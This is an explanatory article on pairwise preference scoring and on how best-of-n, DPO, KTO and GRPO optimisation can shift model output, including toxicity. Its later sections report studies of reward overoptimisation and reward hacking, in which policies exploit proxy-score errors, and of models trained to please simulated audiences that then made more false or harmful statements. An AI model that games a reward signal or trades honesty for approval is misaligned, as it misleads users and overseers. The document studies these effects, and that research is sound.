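new π_i = (number of wins for i) / (sum over j of n_ij / (π_i + π_j))

If all three strengths start at 1, the first round gives 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the second gives 1.67, 0.94 and 0.43. Only the ratios matter, and A's strength divided by B's goes from 1.5 to 1.78 to 1.94 and eventually settles at 2.13, whose natural logarithm is 0.76. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the equation to reach the same answer in far fewer rounds. On simulated tournaments of 1,000 players, Zermelo's method took more than 1,200 rounds on average, and Newman's took 12.

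Both methods fail if a post wins every comparison, because raising its score always improves the fit, which makes the best score infinite. More generally, the scores are finite only if a chain of wins leads from every post to every other. Newman suggests giving each post two imaginary comparisons with an average post, one win and one loss. If A beats B 10–0, A's score is then about 2.8 higher than B's, which gives A a 94% chance of beating B. That seems reasonable after ten straight wins.

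### Elo ratings

Researchers often report Bradley–Terry scores on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, so one unit of Bradley–Terry score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. On this scale, posts A, B and C have ratings of about 131, 0 and −131. Some leaderboards add a constant such as 1,500 to every rating, which makes the numbers look like chess ratings but doesn't change the gaps between them.

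A win rate converts in the same way. Suppose a trained model's posts win 57.5% of their comparisons with posts from the untrained one. The excess win rate, meaning the share won minus 50 percentage points, is 7.5 points. The trained model's lead is

400 × log10(0.575 / 0.425) ≈ 52.5 Elo points

The Elo gain from a given rise in win rate depends on the starting win rate, though. For a model that already wins 90% of the time, another 7.5 percentage points would add about 255 Elo points. A big jump in Elo can therefore mean that only a few verdicts changed.

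In chess, Elo ratings don't come from a joint fit to all the games. Each game adjusts the ratings of the two players who took part:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the expected result is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. This method gives recent games more influence, which is reasonable for people, whose skill changes. A finished post doesn't get better or worse, so the order of its comparisons shouldn't affect its rating, but here it does. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, K is 32, and A wins seven comparisons out of ten. A finishes 43 points ahead if the seven wins come first, and 127 points ahead if the three losses come first. Fitting all ten results jointly puts A 147 points ahead in either order.

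In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured the problem by simulating 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffling the results. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. When it won only slightly more than half, a single ordering could rank the worse model higher, especially with a large K. This is a serious weakness when comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because the two versions may differ by only a few percentage points.

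Averaging the ratings over at least 100 shuffles of the comparisons largely removed their dependence on order. *HumorRank* (2026), a leaderboard for models that write jokes, averages over ten shuffles. *SciArena* (2025), which ranks models by how well they answer questions about scientific literature, fits all the votes at once, so their order doesn't affect the ratings. Both projects use the name Elo, so readers can't tell from the name alone which method produced the ratings.

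### Win rates, votes and reward models

An experimenter who only wants to know whether training helped may not need a joint fit, and can more simply compare every new text with a fixed baseline, such as the untrained model's text on the same subject, and report the share of wins. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) takes a similar approach in one experiment, but reports wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons. A 57.5% win rate with no ties is a lead of 15 percentage points by that measure, so it helps to check which measure each paper uses before comparing results.

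A baseline win rate is easy to understand, but it is limited evidence of how two trained models would do against each other. If one beats the baseline 60% of the time and the other 70%, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the second would beat the first 61% of the time. That prediction could easily be wrong if the two models win for different reasons. A weak baseline also makes models hard to tell apart, because several may beat it almost every time.

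If several judges or simulated users see the same pair, an experimenter can let the majority decide. Majority voting reduces noise but ignores the margin, so 11 votes to 10 counts the same as 21 to 0. It also makes small preferences look large. If each of 21 judges independently has a 57.5% chance of preferring the new text, the majority will prefer it about 76% of the time. Scoring the majority decisions instead of the individual votes therefore raises the new text's Elo lead from about 52 points to almost 200.

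Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, had twelve language models compare each pair of arguments from online debates three times, and took the majority vote to make the verdicts more stable. At most 7.75% of the verdicts differed between runs, so the vote had little noise to remove, and voting cannot correct a mistake that a model makes in every run. The models agreed only moderately with people. The best of them, a 70B Llama, reached a kappa of 0.493 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement).

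None of these methods can score a text that no judge has seen, which is what an optimiser needs when a policy keeps writing new ones. A reward model solves this by calculating a score, r, from the text itself. For each judged pair, training reduces the loss

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))))

This loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with scores that now come from a neural network. If the network scores both texts equally, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.38 if the network scores the winner 0.76 higher, and rises to 1.14 if it scores the winner 0.76 lower. The pairs that the network gets most wrong therefore have the most influence on training.

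The method can work with little data. In experiments on political texts, Licht and colleagues found that a small model trained on 2,000 pairs usually ranked texts as well as much larger models given only instructions and a few examples.

A reward model also lacks a fixed zero point, and the problem is usually worse. In most preference data, judges compare two texts written for the same prompt, so training never compares texts from different prompts. Adding 5 to the reward of every post about a bombing, and nothing to posts about football, would not change the loss. A difference in reward may therefore be meaningful only between posts about the same article.

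### Ties and the order of the texts

When a judge can't choose between two texts, the simplest solution is to count the tie as half a win for each, which needs no change to the formula. Ocampo and colleagues instead record a tie as one win in each direction. This treats the texts equally, but it gives a tie the weight of two comparisons, so it pulls their scores together more strongly. Newman describes a third option, due to Davidson, which adds a parameter for how often evenly matched texts tie. The scores can then reflect the fact that texts of similar strength tie more often than texts of very different strength.

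Position bias, a judge's tendency to prefer a text because of where it appears, is a bigger problem. A researcher can detect it by showing the judge the same two texts again in the opposite order. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, where four language models picked the better of two summaries of similar length, drawn from summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles. Swapping the summaries changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt's layout.

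In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the first summary when the article came before the summaries, and the second when the article came after them. A developer who corrects for a judge's bias therefore can't assume that the correction will still work with a new prompt.

Position bias also varies greatly between judges. On another set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates almost no position bias for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a moderate preference for the second text in GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one in Claude Haiku 4.5. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25% of swapped pairs and Llama 3 8B on 76%.

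Position bias can easily produce a false result. Suppose a judge picks the first text automatically in half of all comparisons and judges fairly in the rest. If an experimenter always puts the trained model's post first, that post will win 75% of the time even when training has changed nothing. Reward models that compare two texts directly have the same weakness. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers moved one such model's score on a test by 46.2 percentage points.

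Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring either model on average, but the bias still adds noise to the data. Judging every pair in both orders is more thorough. If a judge gives A an 80% chance of being better when A comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, Liusie and colleagues would record the average, 60%. Using both orders doubles the number of judgements, so they also suggest estimating the judge's overall bias and subtracting it from each verdict.

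When a judge gives only verdicts, the experimenter has to decide what to do with pairs on which the two orders disagree. Suppose that, of 100 pairs, A wins 45 in both orders, B wins 25 in both orders, and 30 depend on the order. Counting those 30 as ties gives A a win rate of 60%. Dropping them raises it to 64%, because it removes the pairs whose texts the judge found hardest to separate. Raychev and colleagues drop such pairs when they train a policy, which makes sense if the aim is a clean training signal. But anyone who reports a win rate should say which method they used.

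Zarei and colleagues found that letting judges answer "equal" to avoid forced guesses, with no other change, made verdicts less consistent overall in six of eight settings. Often a judge would pick a winner in one order and call the texts equal in the other. The option worked much better when judges assessed one quality at a time, such as fluency or informativeness, and first wrote an analysis of each summary. Adding both the option and the analysis to this kind of judging cut inconsistency by 44% to 65%. Much of that gain came from judges answering "equal" in both orders, so they picked fewer winners. Zarei and colleagues had no human judgements to compare with, so they can't say whether the remaining verdicts were any closer to what people prefer.

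### What a single score leaves out

Even perfectly reliable judgements lose information when they become scores. The fitted scores depend only on how often each pair of posts was compared and how many comparisons each post won in total. In the example with A, B and C, the totals were 15, 10 and 5. Suppose instead that A beats B 10–0, B beats C 10–0, and A and C split their comparisons 5–5. The totals are the same, so the fitted scores are still 0.76, 0 and −0.76. These scores predict that A will beat C about 82% of the time, although A won only half of their comparisons.

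The model fits a cycle even worse. If A beats B 7–3, B beats C 7–3 and C beats A 7–3, every post has ten wins and every score is zero. The model then gives each post a 50% chance of winning each comparison, although each pair had a clear winner. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the problem by comparing the number of pairs with the number of scores. A hundred posts form 4,950 pairs, each with its own win probability, but their scores contain only 99 independent differences, so they cannot reproduce every possible set of probabilities.

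*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an exact test for whether any set of scores could fit perfectly. The logarithms of the odds must sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. In the original example, the sum is 0.85 + 0.85 − 1.39, or about 0.31. With only ten comparisons per pair, luck could easily explain a difference from zero that small. In the cycle, the sum is 2.54.

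Individual judges don't seem to produce many cycles. Zarei and colleagues found cycles in at most 1.7% of the sets of three summaries for which a judge picked the same winner in both orders for every pair. Only a minority of sets met this condition, however, because position bias made the rest impossible to rank.

A group's preferences can form a cycle even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose one reader ranks three posts A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, and *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses it to show that the usual kind of reward model, which gives each text one score, cannot represent such a group's preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model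 that can represent cycles by giving each text several numbers, but it no longer provides a single score to maximise.

A score can also hide a divided audience when preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose 57.5% of readers love a lurid post and the rest can't stand it. A second post wins 57.5% of its comparisons because everyone finds it very slightly better than the alternative. Both posts lead the alternative by about 52 Elo points, so optimising the score doesn't favour the second. For a developer worried about toxicity, this may be the most important information the score hides, because the readers a hostile post attacks are likely to be in the minority that voted against it.

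Ratings also depend on the pool. If C drops out of the original example, A's lead over B rises from 131 Elo points to 147, even though the verdicts about A and B are the same. The effect can be much larger with real models. Raychev and colleagues give a 4B policy trained by a 4B judge a peak rating of 961 in one pool and 1,488 in another. A rating is meaningful only relative to others from the same fit, so subtracting a gold judge's rating of a policy from a proxy judge's rating of it is not meaningful.

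Changing the judge can matter as much as changing the pool. The four judges that Zarei and colleagues tested agreed fairly well on which models wrote the best summaries, but their agreement on individual pairs was only fair to moderate, with kappas between 0.29 and 0.52. That may be good enough for a leaderboard, where disagreements can average out over many texts. Such disagreement is more worrying when the verdicts are used to train a policy, which learns from the individual pairs.

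Finally, a score records wins but not the reasons for them. When Zarei and colleagues let the summaries vary in length, the longer one won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner. When they kept every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, that fell to 57%. A model optimised only on the first set of scores could have raised them by writing longer summaries.

A good statistical fit doesn't protect against this. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that if judges consistently favour a familiar format, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that habit perfectly. The judgements will still pass the loop test, even if the same judges would choose differently after careful thought. Some faults don't show up in individual pairs. In one of the runs that Raychev and colleagues rated highly, 94% of the stories opened with the same line, which a judge reading two stories at a time is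 unlikely to notice.

### Scoring hostility

Pairwise judgements can also measure a side effect such as hostility. An experimenter asks which of two posts is more hostile, rather than which is better, and the same formula gives each post a hostility score. These scores can separate mild from severe abuse more finely than a "toxic" or "not toxic" label.

*Concept-Guided Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Pairwise Comparison Scoring of Texts* (Wu, Tucker and colleagues, 2023) scored 500 political tweets for aversion to Republicans and, separately, to Democrats. GPT-3.5 first summarised each tweet, identified which party it was mainly about, and decided whether it criticised or expressed dislike of that party. It then compared pairs of tweets using these notes and the original text. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, counted ties as half-wins, fitted a Bradley–Terry model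 and rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

The results look sensible. The tweet with the highest score for aversion to Republicans called for the public execution of Donald Trump and his associates. One near the middle described Republicans as radicalised and unhinged, and the lowest-scoring one only reported a Republican leader's remarks about the southern border.

Three people had also labelled each tweet as averse to a party or not. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the number of people who saw aversion to Republicans, and 0.61 for Democrats. Without the notes, the correlations fell to 0.55 and 0.56, so a good part of the accuracy came from telling the judge what to look for. Wordfish, a popular method that scores texts from word counts, had correlations of only 0.03 and 0.04 on the same tweets.

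Wu and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary classifier by labelling every tweet above the average score as averse. They measured success with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect labels. The pairwise method scored 0.84 for Republicans and 0.79 for Democrats, while a classifier trained on 3,000 hand-labelled tweets scored 0.81 for both. The pairwise method needed only 200 labelled tweets, which they used to refine their instructions.

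Aversion in this study is much broader than toxicity, because it includes criticism and distrust. A calm tweet that blames a party for a failed policy could score well above zero. An experimenter who wants to measure abuse would have to ask about abuse and check whether the order of the texts affects the judgements, since a judge with a strong position bias will show it whatever the question.

The missing zero point causes more trouble for hostility than for quality. Roughly a third of the tweets expressed aversion to each party, so the average score was a workable cutoff. In a pool with almost no hostile tweets, the same cutoff could label many harmless ones as hostile. And if every post in a pool became more abusive by the same amount, the scores wouldn't change. To find out whether training has made a model more hostile, an experimenter has to put posts from before and after training in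 the same pool and have one judge compare them. Even then, the scores only show which set is more hostile. Deciding whether either set is acceptable requires a fixed standard, such as reference posts that people have already rated.

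## How optimising a score changes the text

A score affects text only when a developer uses it to choose between texts or to train the model that writes them. The methods need different data, and they differ in how much the same difference in score changes the model's output. A reward that slightly favours abuse might have little effect with one method but make most of the output abusive with another.

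In a hypothetical example for comparing the methods, 2% of the posts a model writes about an article are toxic. A toxic post scores one point higher than an otherwise similar clean one, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means it wins 73% of head-to-head comparisons.

### Picking the best of n

Best-of-n keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates, as Nextdoor did with two subject lines. It needs only a prompt, a model and a way to score texts. The model's parameters stay the same, so the effect ends when the developer stops selecting. Only the order of the scores matters, so the top post wins whether it leads by 0.01 points or by 10.

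With n = 16, the chance that at least one candidate is toxic is 1 − 0.98^16, or 28%. If toxic posts always outscored clean ones, 28% of published posts would be toxic. But wit, length and other things also affect the score. If they spread the scores in a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, the toxic share falls to about 8%.

Researchers usually measure how far a method has moved a model, using the KL divergence. For each text the optimised model writes, they take the logarithm of how many times more likely the text is under the optimised model than under the original, then average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

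For best-of-n, the calculation needs only the rank of each text. Sort everything the model might write by score, and give each text a rank u from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An ordinary text is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. The best of n has the density n·u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 because all the other candidates must rank lower. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives the divergence as an integral over the ranks:

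∫ n·u^(n−1) × log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n−1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats. Doubling n adds slightly less than 0.7 nats, so even 60,000 candidates give only about 10 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a model that can write just two texts, each half the time. However large n gets, selection can at most pick the better text every time, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact for long posts, which a model rarely writes twice, but it could greatly overestimate the divergence for short subject lines.

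### Fine-tuning on the winners

Writing 16 candidates for every post takes a lot of compute. A developer can instead generate candidates for a limited set of prompts and train the model only on the highest-scoring one for each, so that it learns to write such texts at the first attempt. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta used best-of-n outputs this way to train Llama 2.

If the model copied the winners perfectly, one round of training with n = 16 would have the same effect as best-of-16, and a second round, with candidates from the trained model, would match best-of-256. In the extreme case where toxic posts always win, the toxic share would rise from 2% to 28% after the first round and to 99% after the second.

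Training on readers' choices between two posts has a milder effect. If a toxic post beats a clean one 73% of the time, 2.9% of the winning posts are toxic. If a developer trained on those winners and repeated the process with new pairs from each new model, 12% of the model's posts would be toxic after five rounds and 54% after ten. Real models copy the winners less exactly, and they may learn some other feature of them, as when Nextdoor's fine-tuned model learned to repeat the opening of each post.

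### Rewards with a KL penalty

Nothing in these methods holds the model near its starting point. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away, as in Meta's training of AdLlama. Write π0(y) for the starting model's probability of writing text y, π(y) for the new model's, and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

J(π) = average of r(y) − β × KL(π, π0)

where β sets the price of each nat of divergence. The best possible policy has a simple form:

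π*(y) = π0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π0(y)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of the reward in J(π) leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is largest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as a belief update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

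Researchers call this exponential tilting. It multiplies the odds of a toxic post by exp(1/β) if toxicity is worth one point, so the new toxic share is

0.02 × exp(1/β) / (0.98 + 0.02 × exp(1/β))

The share of toxic posts rises from 2% to 5.3% at β = 1, 13.1% at β = 0.5 and 99.8% at β = 0.1. Only the ratio of their score advantage to β matters, so a weak penalty can turn a slight preference into a large change. If toxic posts won 57.5% of comparisons, their advantage would be 0.3 points, and they would still make up about 30% of the output at β = 0.1.

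These figures assume that toxic and clean posts have the same spread of scores, apart from the one-point bonus. They also assume that the model can produce any mix of posts and that training runs until it finds the best mix, although developers often stop sooner. Finally, they assume that the bonus stays the same as toxic posts become common, although real readers might tire of them.

The result also depends on the starting share. If only one post in a million is toxic, tilting with β = 1 raises that to fewer than three in a million, while β = 0.1 raises it to 2.2%. A post with a starting probability of exactly zero stays at zero. If readers dislike toxic posts, the same formula lowers their share. With a one-point disadvantage and β = 1, it falls from 2% to 0.7%.

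### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning needs a reward model and a steady supply of new text to score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO, a method that needs neither. It uses only pairs of texts for the same prompt, a record of which text won, and a frozen copy of the starting model.

DPO uses the tilting formula in reverse. If a model is the best policy for some reward, that reward must be β log(π(y)/π0(y)), plus a constant that is the same for every text with that prompt. The constant cancels when we compare two texts. For a winner w and a loser l, the model's implied lead is

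m = β × [log(π(w)/π0(w)) − log(π(l)/π0(l))]

and DPO trains the model to reduce the usual Bradley–Terry loss, −log(1 / (1 + exp(−m))). Each update makes the winner more probable and the loser less probable, with a strength of β/(1 + exp(m)). The push is therefore strongest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

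A small β lets the model change more before the push fades. Once the winner's probability relative to the loser's has grown tenfold, the push has fallen to less than a fifth of its initial strength at β = 1, but has lost only about a tenth of that strength at β = 0.1.

If many readers judged the same two posts and the toxic one won 73% of the time, DPO would settle at m = 1, which matches the tilting formula. But most datasets contain each pair only once. The loss on a pair with a single verdict keeps falling as m grows, for the same reason that a post with a 10–0 record has an infinite Bradley–Terry score. IPO, a related method, instead aims for a fixed lead and penalises the model for overshooting it.

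The loss also does not directly limit the probability of texts that nobody judged. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give an example with three texts. One judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has seen C. If the model started out equally likely to write A and B, the loss is the same whether it now writes each of them half the time or writes C 98% of the time and A and B 1% each. In a small simulation, DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved probability to sequences outside the data.

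### Thumbs up and thumbs down

A platform usually has one post that somebody liked and another, about something else, that somebody disliked, rather than a liked and a disliked post on the same subject. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method designed for this kind of data. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, after the psychologists whose theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point.

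For each text, KTO computes r = log(π(y)/π0(y)), which shows how much likelier the text has become. It compares this with z, an estimate of how far the model has moved overall. The values that training tries to raise are

liked text: λ_liked / (1 + exp(−β(r − z)))

disliked text: λ_disliked / (1 + exp(β(r − z)))

where the two λs are weights. A crude change that makes liked posts likelier by moving the whole model raises z as well, so it gains little. The model does better by learning what distinguishes the liked posts.

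KTO's update from each text is largest when r is close to z and shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. At β(r − z) = 4 or −4, it is only about 7% of its maximum. DPO still makes large updates on a pair that the model ranks badly, but KTO makes only small ones on such an example. This helps if someone tapped the wrong button, though it can also prevent the model from learning much from feedback that is correct but hard to fit.

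Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or beat DPO on models from 1B to 30B parameters. With a 7B model, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded up to 90% of the liked examples. A company could therefore train on ordinary likes without collecting comparisons, but it would have to decide whether a post that people scrolled past counts as disliked.

Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving liked examples a total weight of 1 to 1.5 times that of disliked ones. They suggest that giving disliked examples more weight may work better for preventing toxicity, but that depends on people disliking toxic posts. If an abusive post gets likes, it enters the training data as a good example.

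### Policy-gradient training

DPO and KTO can learn from a fixed set of existing texts. In policy-gradient training, the model writes new texts as it learns, a reward model scores them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The model can therefore find high-scoring kinds of text that were not in the original data.

A widely used version is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. For each prompt, the model writes a group of texts, and GRPO converts their rewards into advantages:

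advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes texts with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. A limit on the size of each step and a penalty for moving away from the starting model restrict how much the model changes.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the rewards irrelevant. In a group of four texts with rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best text has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the best text had scored 0.01 instead of 1.

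Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out where this training comes to rest. They ignored the limit on step size and found that the result differs from exponential tilting. For two possible answers and very large groups, their formula gives the better answer a share of

[2β²p + 1 + √(1 + 4β²p(1 − p))] / [2(1 + β²)]

where p is its share at the start. If toxicity is the only thing that affects the score, a starting share of 2% becomes about 52% at β = 1. Tilting with the same β gives 5.3%.

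The difference between tilting and GRPO is even larger when toxic posts score only slightly higher than others. Vojnovic and Yun mention that a popular software library sets β to 0.04 by default. At that setting, if toxic posts scored 0.01 points higher, tilting would raise their share from 2% to 2.6%, while GRPO would raise it to more than 99%.

Real posts also differ in ways other than toxicity, which weakens this effect. Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing the scores by their standard deviation is like multiplying the penalty weight β by that standard deviation, so a 0.01-point bonus for toxicity has little effect if other qualities spread the scores widely. The danger is greatest when the posts in a group are equally good in every other respect. As the model's posts become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks and the penalty weakens.

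### When a higher score means worse text

So far, we have assumed that the score is correct. In practice it comes from a reward model that makes errors, and stronger optimisation exploits more of them. Gao and colleagues measured this effect in 2022 by optimising a 1.2B-parameter policy against proxy reward models trained on 90,000 labels from a 6B-parameter gold reward model.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gold reward well:

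best-of-n: gold reward = d × (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b how quickly further optimisation lowers it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b, the gold reward would be 0.72 at n = 16, peak at 0.80 near n = 150 and fall to 0.53 by n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

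Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, so calling 5 nats a safe distance makes little sense without naming the method. In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not increase the gold reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Even when a reward model is right about nearly everything a policy normally writes, its few errors can make the true reward fall as optimisation increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n, which picks the highest-scoring of n texts, to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item. In one of the paper's tests, the proxy agreed perfectly with the true reward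 except among its highest-scoring texts, where a higher score meant a worse text. If those texts are the top 5%, best-of-16 picks one of them 56% of the time and best-of-50 picks one 92% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues also prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of texts can therefore search for the peak without having to check for a second one at a larger n.

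DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but too much optimisation harms its results in much the same way. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO, IPO and SLiC, using seven values of β. They had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and treated its judgements as the gold reward. As the models moved further from their starting points, win rates rose and then fell. IPO was the least prone to this. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

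Runs with a weak penalty did best after a quarter of the data and got worse after that, so even a single pass through the data was too much. Correcting for length changed the shape of the curve but didn't prevent the decline, which suggests that the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

### How much improvement the data can support

More data makes a proxy more accurate, which should let a developer optimise harder before the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues saw this happen but found no clean formula for it. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence budget in nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

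√(min(log M, K))

Their proof makes the simplifying assumptions that every possible text has a gold reward drawn independently from the same bell curve, and that a fraction p of the texts suit any given prompt. The starting policy selects among the suitable texts independently of their rewards. The optimised policy can use the comparisons, and its gain has two separate limits.

The divergence sets the first limit on how far the average score can rise. Raising the average of a bell curve by s standard deviations requires a divergence of at least s²/2 nats, and shifting the whole curve achieves this minimum. A divergence of K nats therefore allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. Best-of-16 has a divergence of 1.84 nats, so its limit is 1.92 standard deviations. Choosing the best of 16 with a perfect score gains about 1.77.

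The second limit comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different texts and the policy has learned nothing about any others. On average, no more than 2pM of these texts suit a given prompt. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies at most √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, so a policy that always found the best suitable text could gain only about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations.

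Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy's gain can come within a factor of about 1.4 of the upper limit when the budgets are large enough. To build this policy, they compare every pair among about √(2M) texts. For each prompt, the policy then draws about e^K of the suitable texts at random and picks the highest-ranked one.

The law implies that returns from more data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises √(log M) by only 40%. Each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence, which for best-of-n means doubling the number of candidates.

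Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70B gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A separate 4B model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the researchers recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach with either best-of-n or exponential tilting. They applied the tilting by reweighting those answers, so they never trained a policy.

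With noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the 0.6B proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the difference is too small to choose between the two. When realistic noise flipped a third of the labels, the fits explained about 95% to 96%, and log M did slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy. The results are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the square root.

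The theorem also describes how high the gold reward peaks, but not how it falls afterwards. The proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons, so a larger divergence budget can never lower the expected gold reward. Real reward models fall short of that ideal, so a developer still has to decide when to stop optimising.

### Toxicity along the curve

All of these curves track a single gold reward, and none of the three experiments that fitted them measured toxicity. The KL divergence can't show whether toxicity rose, because it measures only how much a model has changed. Raising the share of toxic posts from 2% to 50%, with the posts otherwise unchanged, takes only 1.27 nats. That is less than the 1.84 nats of best-of-16, which most researchers would consider mild optimisation. Gao and colleagues make the general point that a well-aimed change can substantially alter a model's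 behaviour with little KL divergence.

More data doesn't necessarily help either. If readers do engage more with abusive posts, the proxy will learn that preference more accurately from a larger set of comparisons. An experimenter would have to rate the texts' toxicity separately, at several points along the curve, to notice the side effect.

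## Experiments with simulated customers, voters and social media users

In *Moloch's Bargain* (October 2025), El and Zou looked for side effects other than toxicity. They trained two models to please simulated shoppers, voters and social media users, then counted how often the models' texts contained false or harmful statements.

In their tables, most of the harms rose, usually by a percentage point or two, but one fell sharply in one model. These results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that competing for an audience consistently makes models less honest and less safe.

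### Training on the audience's favourites

The models were Qwen3-8B, from Alibaba, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta. They wrote one-paragraph sales pitches from Amazon descriptions of electronic goods, short campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models' instructions were to write persuasively but keep to their sources. For social media, for example, the instruction was to write a post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

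A model wrote two texts for each training item. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then played 20 audience members with personas from a dataset of film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter, washed-up actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read both texts, wrote down some thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to support or which post to like. The characters never saw the original description, biography or article, so they could not check a text against its source.

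El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning is one round of fine-tuning on whichever of two texts won the characters' majority vote, along with the reasoning the model wrote before that text. Text feedback adds training to predict the thoughts that all 20 characters wrote down. These thoughts may show what was good or bad about a text, in addition to which one won.

### Gains and harms

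Training usually made both models more popular with the simulated audiences. Qwen improved most on social media, where its excess win rate over the untrained model was 5.4 percentage points with rejection fine-tuning and 7.5 with text feedback. With the same two methods, it gained 2.4 and 3.0 points in elections, but only 0.1 and 0.5 in sales. Llama gained most in sales (6.3 and 5.9 points), followed by elections (4.2 and 4.9) and social media (2.8 and 2.4).

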